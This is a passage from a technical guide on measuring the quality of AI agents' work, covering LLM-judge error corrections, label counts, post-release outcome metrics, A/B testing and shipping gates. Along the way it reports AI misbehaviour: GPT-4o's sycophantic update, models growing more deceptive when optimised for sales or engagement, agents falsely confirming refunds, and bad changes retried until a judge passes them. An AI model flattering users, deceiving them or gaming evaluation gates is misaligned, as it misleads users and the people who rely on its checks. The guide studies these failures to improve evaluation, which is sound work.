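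Another method, maximum likelihood, finds the share of bad work and the two error rates that together make all the observed verdicts most probable. With few labels, it can produce implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits each error rate to a range, calculated from the labelled work, that has a 75% probability of containing the true value. If the judge caught five of 20 bad changes, its specificity would have to lie between about 17% and 38%. The range narrows as the team collects more labels.

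This adds some bias but reduces random error. In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe model outputs, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. A second version groups the work by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, which lowered the mean squared error by up to 23% on the comments and more than 30% on the unsafe outputs. The gains were largest with few labels. Because the errors are squared, a 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

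The paper's theory covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates, while its method uses ranges calculated from the same labels that it then fits. If the fixed values are wrong, more data won't remove the bias, so the unrestricted method eventually does better. The restrictions are therefore most useful to a team that has few labels and can't easily get more.

### Old labels and new agents

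PPI assumes that the labelled sample has the same mix of good and bad work as the rest. Suppose the company labels a sample while 80% of its changes are good and keeps using the result after quality falls to 60%. PPI would subtract the old correction of 11.8 points from the new pass rate of 87.6% and give 75.8%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 60%, because it assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

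But a judge's sensitivity and specificity often differ between agents, because some agents make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly estimated that Gemma was more accurate, but overestimated the difference at 14.9 points.

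On mathematics questions, J was higher and looked similar for both models, but the shared correction still made Gemma appear 8.9 points behind when the two were nearly tied. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting it with its uncertainty. A large difference in J rules out a shared correction, which can still mislead when the difference is small. If J is low, the team should make a weaker claim rather than switch formulas to get the result it wants.

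Correcting a judge's verdicts with error rates measured on a different kind of work is risky. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used model judges to estimate what share of the labels in part of an image benchmark were wrong. Correcting the verdicts with error rates from four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while using error rates measured against human labels gave 48%.

### How much a judge can save

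Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on any such method. Let b be the share of the agent's work that is good and r the judge's rate of agreement with the reference judgements. If r is at least 0.5 but no higher than b, then 100 human labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge can't give a more precise estimate of b than 200 human labels alone.

The limit follows from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

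1 / (1 − ρ²)

and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever r is no higher than b. The reason is easiest to see with a very good agent. If only 5% of its work is bad and the judge is wrong about 5% of cases, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are bad items to count. Measuring those mistakes well enough to correct for them then takes about as many labels as counting the bad items directly.

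The proof assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of labels, and an unbiased method that uses no information about the judge except its verdicts. The constrained method of Shen and colleagues allows some bias, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The company's judge agrees 81.8% of the time and 80% of the work is good, so the condition for the factor of two narrowly fails. That doesn't help the company, because ρ² is only 0.094 and the general formula gives a factor of 1.10, which means 100 labels with the judge are worth at most 110 without it.

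In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on multiple-choice questions it was often much lower. A judge can save more labels if checking the work is much easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, for example, the limit rises from two to four. Letting the judge run code or query a database may therefore save more labels than a better formula would. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes or no also helps somewhat.

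### Bounding a bias without human labels

A team can measure some biases without human labels, for example by reformatting an answer without changing its content and seeing how far the score moves. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a way to use such measurements to limit the effect of bias on scores. The method scores a batch of answers, makes many small changes that should not affect the scores, and measures the typical shift. It then pulls the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, in amounts that guarantee, with high probability, that another change of the same kind will move the scores by no more than a set tolerance.

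On a benchmark of 500 chatbot questions, the adjusted rankings correlated 61–99% with the original ones across four judges. The paper inconsistently gives the tolerance as both 0.5 and 0.05, and one of the correlations as both 88% and 81%.

The guarantee applies only to that batch and to biases no larger than the measured ones. It also doesn't cover accuracy, so a judge that overlooks the same bug however the code is formatted would easily pass this test. The method can keep formatting from changing the result of a close comparison, but a team still needs labels to find out how much of its work is good.

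### How many labels a claim needs

The number of labels depends on what the team wants to claim. The figures below are for simple random samples, at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| About 80% of the work is good, within 10 points | about 60 |
| About 80% of the work is good, within 5 points | about 250 |
| The judge catches about 25% of bad work, within 10 points | about 70 bad examples, or 360 random ones if 20% are bad |
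| A new agent with 85% good work beats one with 80% | about 900 for each agent, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
| Fewer than 1% of shipped changes are bad | about 300, all of them good |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Ruling out rare failures also takes a large sample. If a share f of the work is bad, the chance of finding nothing wrong in n random checks is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of f ≈ 3/n. A team that checks 300 changes and finds no failures can claim, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% are bad. With only 30 checks and no failures, the limit is almost 10%. If the team finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 470 checks to make the same 1% claim.

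This rule assumes that the checks catch every failure. If people review only the changes that the company's judge flags among 300 and find nothing bad, the limit is about 3/(0.25 × 300), or 4%, because the judge catches only a quarter of bad changes. If human reviewers check all 300 but miss a fifth of defects, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

### When the people disagree

All these formulas treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues state this openly, and assume that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements.

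Human labelling errors can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of the company's changes at random. They call 40 of the 800 good changes bad and 10 of the 200 bad ones good, which leaves 230 changes labelled bad. A perfect judge would fail 190 of these and pass the other 40, so its specificity would appear to be 83%. But if people and the judge make the same mistakes, for instance because a confidently worded summary misleads them both, the judge looks more accurate than it is. This is another reason to remove the summary before anyone labels the work.

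To measure disagreement, two people can label the same changes independently. Suppose that out of 100 changes, both call 76 good and 14 bad, and they disagree about the other ten, each calling five of them good. They agree 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. That kappa is a more realistic standard for the judge than perfect agreement, though the company's judge, at 0.27, would fall well short of it.

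The two reviewers should then discuss the ten disputed changes before a third person decides. Some disputes come from carelessness and have a clear answer. Others arise because the criterion is vague, so the team should rewrite it and relabel the affected changes. If the reviewers understand the criterion the same way and still disagree, the team can report the result both ways. In this example, between 76% and 86% of the changes are good, and more labels from the same two people won't narrow that range much.

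Reviewers may also differ in strictness. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions that relies on expert evaluators, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may not be available later. One precaution is to mix in some human-written work that the team has already accepted and compare the agent's approval rate with the rate for that work, as METR did.

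## Reading what happens after release

Some faults show up only after work has shipped, when engineers undo a change or a customer complains. Outcome metrics count these events. They don't need human labels, and they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But they detect a fault only after users have run into it, and they miss any fault that nobody notices or acts on.

### Which outcomes to count

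| Outcome | What it suggests | Rough wait | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert (engineers undo a change) | The change did harm or nobody wanted it | hours to weeks | a change of plan, or another fault in the same release |
| Incident (a failure that needs an urgent response) | The change had a serious fault | minutes to months | heavy traffic, hardware, other changes |
| Rework of the same lines | The code was wrong or hard to use | weeks to months | new requirements |
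| Repeat contact from a customer | The reply didn't solve the problem | days to weeks | a new question, or a thank-you |
| Retention (customers who stay) | The product is worth having | months | prices, contracts, competitors |
| Sales | The offer persuaded people | minutes to weeks | season, advertising, false promises |

A team can replace these rough waits with its own by measuring how long after merging its past reverts came. Suppose 80% of the reverts at the invented company, whose agent proposes 1,000 changes a month, come within 14 days. The company can then track the share of changes that engineers revert within 14 days, leaving out changes merged more recently than that. Including them would make last week's changes look better than last month's because they have had less time to fail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code review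 at 224 organisations, similarly counts only merges and reviews that happen within eight weeks of a pull request's submission.

A revert is fairly good evidence of a fault, because engineers rarely undo a change that works and that people want. The lack of a revert is much weaker evidence that a change is good, because the change may sit in code that nobody has opened since.

### Tracing an outcome to its cause

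To learn from an outcome, a team has to know which piece of work it came from. Each shipped item therefore needs an identifier, along with a record of the model and instructions used to produce it and the evaluators' verdicts on it.

Reverts are the easiest corrections to trace because Git, the version-control system most teams use, writes the identifier of the undone change into the revert's description by default. An engineer who corrects the fault by hand leaves no such link. A script can look up which change last touched the corrected lines, but it sometimes identifies the wrong one, such as a change that only altered the spacing. If the fault was a missing line, the script has no earlier version of the line to look up.

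Incidents often have more than one cause. Say an agent changes the shop's refund function to return pence instead of pounds, and a week later another agent writes a report that assumes the function returns pounds. Each change passes its own tests, but the report shows refunds at 100 times their real value. Recording both changes as contributing causes is more useful than blaming one.

For customer replies, the team can match later messages to the agent's reply by customer and order number. Retention and sales can't be traced to a single reply, since a customer may renew a subscription despite a bad answer or cancel after a good one. The team can use them only to judge a version of the agent, by comparing groups of customers who dealt with different versions.

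### Comparing two versions at random

If the company switches to a new version of its agent in May and reverts go up, the new version may be worse, or May's tasks may have been harder. A randomised comparison, or A/B test, can separate these explanations. It assigns each task at random to the old or the new version as it arrives, so that both get a similar mix of tasks.

The company should compare versions of the agent on all the tasks it assigned, including those where the agent shipped nothing. Suppose each version gets 1,000 tasks. The old one ships 900 changes and engineers revert 36 of them, or 4%. The new one ships 600 and engineers revert 18, or 3%. The new version has the lower revert rate, perhaps only because it gave up on the hard tasks, but it leaves the company with 582 lasting changes instead of 864.

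The number of changes needed depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. For two versions with revert rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 4% to 6%, the formula gives

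7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The company therefore needs about 3,720 changes in all. Its agent takes nearly four months to make that many, and the last changes need another 14 days to reach the end of their window. By then the company would expect about 74 reverts from the old version and 112 from the new one.

| Difference to detect | Changes per version | Time at 1,000 changes a month |
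|---|---|---|
| Reverts rise from 4% to 8% | about 550 | 5 weeks |
| Reverts rise from 4% to 6% | about 1,860 | nearly 4 months |
| Reverts rise from 4% to 5% | about 6,700 | over a year |
| Incidents rise from 0.5% to 1% | about 4,700 | 9 months |

Even after four months, the company would have a one-in-five chance of missing a rise in the revert rate from 4% to 6%, and its estimate of the difference would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points. A company of this size can use reverts to catch a much worse version, but not to choose between two of similar quality.

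A common mistake is to check the results repeatedly and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each check.

The other mistake is to treat related changes as independent. The company may prefer to assign whole repositories to a version, because a bad change by one version can break the other version's work in the same code. But changes in one repository tend to succeed or fail together. With m changes in each repository and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the company needs

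1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many changes. With 20 changes in each and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.95, which turns nearly four months into more than seven.

### Early measures for late outcomes

A surrogate is an early measure that a team uses in place of a late outcome. For example, the company might care about incidents over the next six months but judge a version by how many of its changes need rework within 14 days.

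Medicine has long used surrogates, sometimes with bad results. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs in patients whose heartbeats had responded to them. The drugs had improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but they increased deaths. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

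An early measure therefore needs more than a good correlation with the late outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition: once the early measure is known, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the late outcome. For the company, this means that among changes with the same amount of early rework, later incidents must not depend on which version wrote the change. *The Surrogate Index* (Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) adds that if the link between the early measure and the late outcome is learned from old data, it must still hold for the new cases.

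Suppose that in the company's old records, 5% of the changes that needed early rework later caused an incident, compared with 1% of the others. The old version's changes need early rework 10% of the time and the new version's only 6%. If the conditions hold, the new version lowers the incident rate:

- old version: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.40%
- new version: 0.06 × 5% + 0.94 × 1% = 1.24%

But the new version's code may need less rework because it is so convoluted that engineers avoid touching it. If 1.5% of the changes without early rework later cause an incident, the new version's overall incident rate is 1.71%, and the company would draw the wrong conclusion from the surrogate.

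Early data can't rule this out. The company can look at past A/B tests that ran long enough to measure both rework and incidents, and check whether the version with less rework also had fewer incidents. Past tests are weaker evidence for a version that works very differently from its predecessors, so it is worth running a few comparisons long enough to measure incidents too. *The Surrogate Index* also recommends combining several early measures, since together they are more likely to capture all the ways a version affects the late outcome.

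### More work, but how much more value?

The amount of work shipped is the easiest number to collect after release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that made this number its goal. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

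The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and allowed for other causes by comparing them with developers whose use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. With two other methods, the estimated average effect of adoption was 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

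The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers didn't reach the goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. These figures don't measure what the extra code did for customers. Spending per pull request on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The company was unusually well placed to gain from AI because it had many new repositories and no limits on tool use.

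*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether more code leads to more finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compares each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

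| What they counted | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Faster coding doesn't increase releases much if these steps take as long as before.

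The study also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of the new apps found almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data fit both explanations. The study measured quality only through ratings and downloads, and it left out software that companies build for their own use. A better version of an existing app wouldn't count as a new app, and a single release can contain more improvements than it used to, so the true gain in value could be larger than these figures suggest, though it is still very unlikely to be near seventeenfold.

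### What a flat revert rate can hide

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as output doubled. Reverts per developer rose, but by less than the number of pull requests (1.4 times compared with 1.8 times). These figures are less reassuring than they look because they depend on how engineers find something to revert.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, so fewer people were reading the code closely enough to notice a fault.

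Leaving aside reverts of good changes,

revert rate = share of shipped changes that are bad × share of bad changes that somebody undoes

Suppose a team ships 1,000 changes a month, 10% of them bad, and engineers find and undo 40% of the bad ones. Later the team ships 2,000 a month, 15% of them bad, but engineers find and undo only 27% of the bad ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
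| Bad changes | 100 | 300 |
| Reverted | 40 | about 80 |
| Revert rate | 4% | 4% |
| Bad changes left in place | 60 | about 220 |

The revert rate is the same in both months, but nearly four times as many bad changes stay in the code. If quality and detection had stayed the same, doubling the output would still have doubled that number.

Growth in the number of changes can also lower the revert rate by itself. Reverts in April often undo work from March, when there were fewer changes, so dividing them by April's larger total makes the rate too low. A team can avoid this by tracking each month's changes separately and counting the ones that engineers eventually revert.

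He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This comparison misses fixes by other people and faults that surface after two weeks. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, and don't rule out slower damage. In the survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals behind Google's 2025 DORA report, respondents who used AI more reported faster delivery, but also more failed releases and unplanned fixes. The survey shows only a correlation and relies on what people remember.

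Review has declined in some places but not others. The typical public project that Agarwal and colleagues studied merged almost nothing without review in any month. *Comprehension Audits* found that the review rate for agents' pull requests was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The review rate was lowest among the most heavily automated developers, falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

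A team that reduces human review can't tell from reverts alone whether doing so was safe. It can have someone read a random sample of shipped changes every month, with the same care each time, so that the chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on how busy the other reviewers are. Distinguishing a 10% rate of bad changes from a 15% rate takes about 680 readings in each period, so a small team would need to combine several months of samples.

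### Good numbers for bad reasons

Some outcome metrics can improve when the work gets worse. In customer support, for example, the share of customers who don't write again within seven days can rise because more of them have given up.

Suppose the kettle shop's agent answers 1,000 customers a month and 700 don't write again. The shop calls a random 100 of the 700 and finds that 75 had their problem solved. If everyone who did write again still had a problem, the agent solved about 525 cases. The shop then tries a version that makes it harder to reach a person. Now 800 customers don't write again, but only 60 of the 100 the shop calls had their problem solved, which suggests about 480 solved cases. The share of customers who don't write again has risen by ten points, while the number of solved cases has fallen by about 45.

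Timing can also mislead. The shop promises refunds within five working days, usually a full week. An agent that falsely confirms a refund, as the agents in Advani's customer-service conversations often did, would probably keep the customer quiet until the seven days are up. The window has to be long enough for the customer to check their bank account and complain. Better still, a script can check whether the shop paid the refund.

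A randomised test doesn't protect a team from choosing the wrong outcome to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific measure of sycophancy to set against the good results, and it released the update.

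Adding more users to the A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because people often like flattery, at least for a while. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to train the update, and it thought this had weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test therefore measured users' approval of a model that OpenAI had just trained partly to win that approval.

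Optimising a model for outcomes such as sales can push it towards deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of competition.

| Competition | Gain | What else rose |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | deceptive marketing by 14.0% |
| Winning elections | 4.9% more votes | disinformation by 22.3%, populist rhetoric by 12.5% |
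| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | disinformation by 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3% |

This happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to the starting level, so 188.6% more disinformation is almost three times as much as before but may still be a small share of the posts. Simulated audiences may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. Real customers can return a product and tell others about it, which makes deception less profitable over time, but a team that tracks nothing after the sale would never learn this.

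A shop with a sales agent should therefore decide, before testing a new version, what would show that sales rose for a bad reason. It could count returns over the following months and check a random sample of sales messages for false claims. If sales and false claims both rise, the extra sales are not a reason to ship the new version.

### Replit's evaluation system

Replit, whose agent builds complete apps from plain-language descriptions, evaluates it using a benchmark, A/B tests and a search through records of failures. Its users usually start without any code or tests, so Replit lacks much of what other companies use to check an agent.

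Replit first optimised its agent for SWE-bench, where an agent fixes faults in existing projects. In a talk for MLOps Community, Replit's James Austin said the team came to realise that this was easy to measure but that its users wanted to build their own ideas from scratch.

Replit therefore helped create *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of work. Its tasks come from real use of Replit's product and cover 15 apps. One agent builds an app from only a description of what it should do. A second agent then opens the finished app in a browser, works out where everything is, and follows a test plan written in plain language, such as making a booking. The second agent's verdicts matched those of human experts on 99% of 1,082 individual steps. Even at that rate, errors add up over a whole app. If a plan has 20 steps and the errors are independent, the evaluator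 gets every step right for only about 82% of apps.

The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, built a fully correct app on the first attempt in 46% of cases. Seven of the nine models did worse when adding features to their own code than when adding them to a clean version, a difference that a benchmark of single tasks would have missed. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 87.8% by May 2026. That figure comes from a set of 24 apps built from scratch, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46%. He also reports that Replit, in which his employer Georgian is an investor, runs the benchmark about ten times a week to decide whether its own releases can ship.

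ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own description of the system, says that several updates looked promising in controlled tests but made things worse in real use. Replit therefore runs A/B tests on most changes to the agent, including new prompts, tools and models. It measures whether users continue, what a session costs, how users seem to feel, and whether they publish an app.

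These averages are hard to interpret. If the agent works for longer, it may be doing more for the user or repeating steps without making progress. If it costs less, it may have become more efficient or stopped doing something useful. To find out which, Replit's engineers have to look at what happened in the sessions, but there are far too many to read.

They use a system called Telescope to sort them. It works in four steps.

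1. Telescope puts each session back together from the user's messages, the agent's replies, tool calls and errors.
2. It writes a short summary of what went wrong.
3. It turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings end up close together.
4. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups summaries that lie close together. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, so new kinds of failure can form a group of their own.

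Engineers can then see which groups are growing and open typical sessions from each. This also helps them notice users who fail without complaining. *How Replit identifies patterns across millions of AI sessions* is a customer story by Braintrust, whose software Replit uses for this. In it, Replit's Luis Héctor Chávez describes how his team looked at where new users dropped out and found that many were struggling to add a login to their apps. No single bug report would have revealed this, and anyone counting complaints would have assumed these users were satisfied.

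Replit also has agents read the records in each group of failures, propose a cause, write and test a fix, and recommend whether to ship it. In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions where the agent's working environment hadn't started properly. The problem didn't stand out in the averages. An agent wrote a fix and a test for the fault, then ran the benchmark to check that normal sessions still worked. Engineers approved and released the fix the same day, and ZenML reports that users' mood then recovered.

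One day is far too short for an A/B test of a rare problem, so the evidence before release came from the new test and the benchmark. The recovery afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group of failures picked out for its growth will often shrink again without a fix. A stronger check would be to give the fix to a random half of new sessions and compare how many in each half fail to start, which could give a result quickly if enough sessions are affected. ZenML's account doesn't include figures on how many of the loop's fixes helped, or how often A/B tests contradicted the benchmark.

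People still decide which failures are worth a night of computing, which tasks belong in the benchmark, and which changes ship. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Platformer that he is bringing on engineers who look at code only right before deployment.

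## Deciding to ship, retry, hold or roll back

A team may have build and test results, a judge's verdict and some outcome data, and these often conflict. The team can ship a change, send it back to the agent, hold it for a person, or release it and roll it back if something goes wrong. The best choice depends on how likely the change is to be good and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Which check may overrule which

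The checks that use the fewest resources usually run first, and they are also the least affected by how an agent describes its work. A confident summary can change a judge's verdict, but it can't change whether the code compiles. This suggests the following order of authority.

- A failed build or fixed rule blocks the change, whatever the other checks found.
- A failed test also blocks it, and the error message goes back to the agent. Since tests can be wrong, a person may overrule one, preferably by correcting the test. The agent and the judge may not.
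- A judge may stop a change that passed the tests, but may not release one that failed them.
- Measurements after release can undo any earlier pass.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tried a sequence like this on coding agents' changes. They first checked for errors that a tool can find without running the code, then ran generated tests that had failed on the original code, and left unresolved cases to a model reviewer. Most of the false rejects came from those unresolved cases. In another experiment, reviewers given structured but unchecked evidence caught more defects but rejected more good work. Official test results reduced both missed defects and false rejects for five of six reviewers, though a team rarely has such complete tests for new work.

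The agent's own decision to submit should count for little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 1,750 runs in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

### The shipping rule

Let G be the gain from a good change and L the loss from a bad one. Compared with holding a change, shipping it pays when

P(good) × G > P(bad) × L

or, put differently, when the odds that the change is good, P(good)/P(bad), are higher than L/G. Of the changes that the invented company's judge passes, 16.3% are bad. The odds are 83.7/16.3, or 5.1, so shipping pays only if a bad change costs less than about five times what a good one gains.

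Odds also make it easy to combine checks. Each result multiplies the odds by

share of good work that gets this result / share of bad work that gets it

Before any check, 80% of the company's changes are good, so the odds that a change is good are 4 to 1. A pass from the judge multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.75, which gives 5.1, and a fail multiplies them by 0.04/0.25, which gives 0.64. Suppose the company also has tests that pass 95% of good changes and 40% of bad ones. If a change passes both, the odds are 4 × 1.28 × 2.375, or about 12. This assumes the tests and the judge make their mistakes independently.

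The table shows what the judge alone is worth to the company on 1,000 changes, counting the gain from one good change as 1.

| Cost of a bad change | Ship everything | Ship what the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 693 |
| 2 | 400 | 468 |
| 4.5 | −100 | 93 |
| 6 | −400 | −132 |

The judge helps only if the loss from a bad change is between 0.64 and 5.1 times the gain from a good one. Below that range, the company should also ship the changes the judge rejects, and above it, the company should ship nothing based only on this judge's approval.

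In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert reviewed agents' repairs to a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. More than 60% of the best agent's repairs that passed the tests were invalid. At that rate, shipping is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad repair is less than two thirds of the benefit from a good one. That is unlikely for a compiler, because so many other programs depend on it.

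Averaging the harm from mistakes can hide large differences, so a team should apply the rule separately to different kinds of work. A mistake in a help page may waste ten minutes, while one in the payment code may outweigh the gains from a year of good changes.

### Why retries weaken a gate

Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad work, and an agent submits a bad change five times with small alterations that don't fix it. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, the change has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing at least once. Resubmitting wouldn't help if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same fault, but such a judge would pass some faults every time.

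Retries also change the mix of work that reaches the gate, because most easy tasks pass on the first attempt and the hard ones are retried repeatedly. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks and has a 10% chance of success per attempt on the other 200. The judge passes all good work and 10% of bad work.

| | Good changes shipped | Bad changes shipped |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 820 | 18 |
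| Up to five attempts | 869 | 62 |

The retries add 49 good changes and 44 bad ones, so they are worthwhile only if the harm from a bad change is less than about 1.1 times the benefit of a good one. The first attempts would be worthwhile even if the harm were 40 times the benefit. The overall share of bad work, 6.6%, doesn't show this difference.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in real code. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each small programming task, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they had.

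They also counted each correct solution as a gain of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. With lower penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models. The tasks were short exercises and the models are now old, so the exact limits matter less than the reason for them.

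Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the ceiling. If a share p of attempts at a task is correct, and the gate passes a share τ of correct attempts and f of wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a correct answer can't exceed

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

For the hard tasks in the example, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%, even with unlimited retries.

Iyengar also measured f for 17 models on one of the benchmarks Stroebl's team used. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong answers from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch. A team that upgrades its agent therefore has to measure the gate's error rates again.

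Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they had a model attempt each problem up to eight times, with a program checking only the final answer. Three mathematicians then read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups. They judged 28% wrong where the first two attempts included both a pass and a fail, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. Two model judges also marked more solutions wrong in the later groups, but far fewer than the mathematicians did, at most 24% in the last group.

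An agent need not be limited to one attempt, and a strict gate without retries can be worse than no gate. When Iyengar filtered single attempts at real software issues through a model verifier, the share of issues solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct changes and the agent could not try again. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more. But this comparison treats a wrong change as no worse than no change. If wrong changes do serious harm, the filter may be worth the lost solutions.

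Retries also work better when the agent learns something specific from the failure. *XFlow* (2026) describes an agent that was changing a login form and stored a length limit as text instead of a number. Without a gate, the agent submitted the change even though a test had failed. With a gate that returned feedback and asked for a revision, it corrected the type and passed the official tests. This is a single case, but the agent repaired the error rather than just making another independent attempt.

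A false reject can lead an agent to damage sound work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused agents of mistakes. The agents' overcorrection fell by about 72% when they had to cite evidence or get a second confirmation from the user before deleting or reversing anything.

A reasonable policy is to allow two or three attempts, return specific errors, and record the attempt number with each shipped change. The team can then measure the share of bad work separately for first and later attempts, and hold the later ones to a stricter standard if necessary.

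### What a second judge adds

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring two of them to approve a change adds less safety than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two judges that each miss 10% of bad changes would both miss only 1%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

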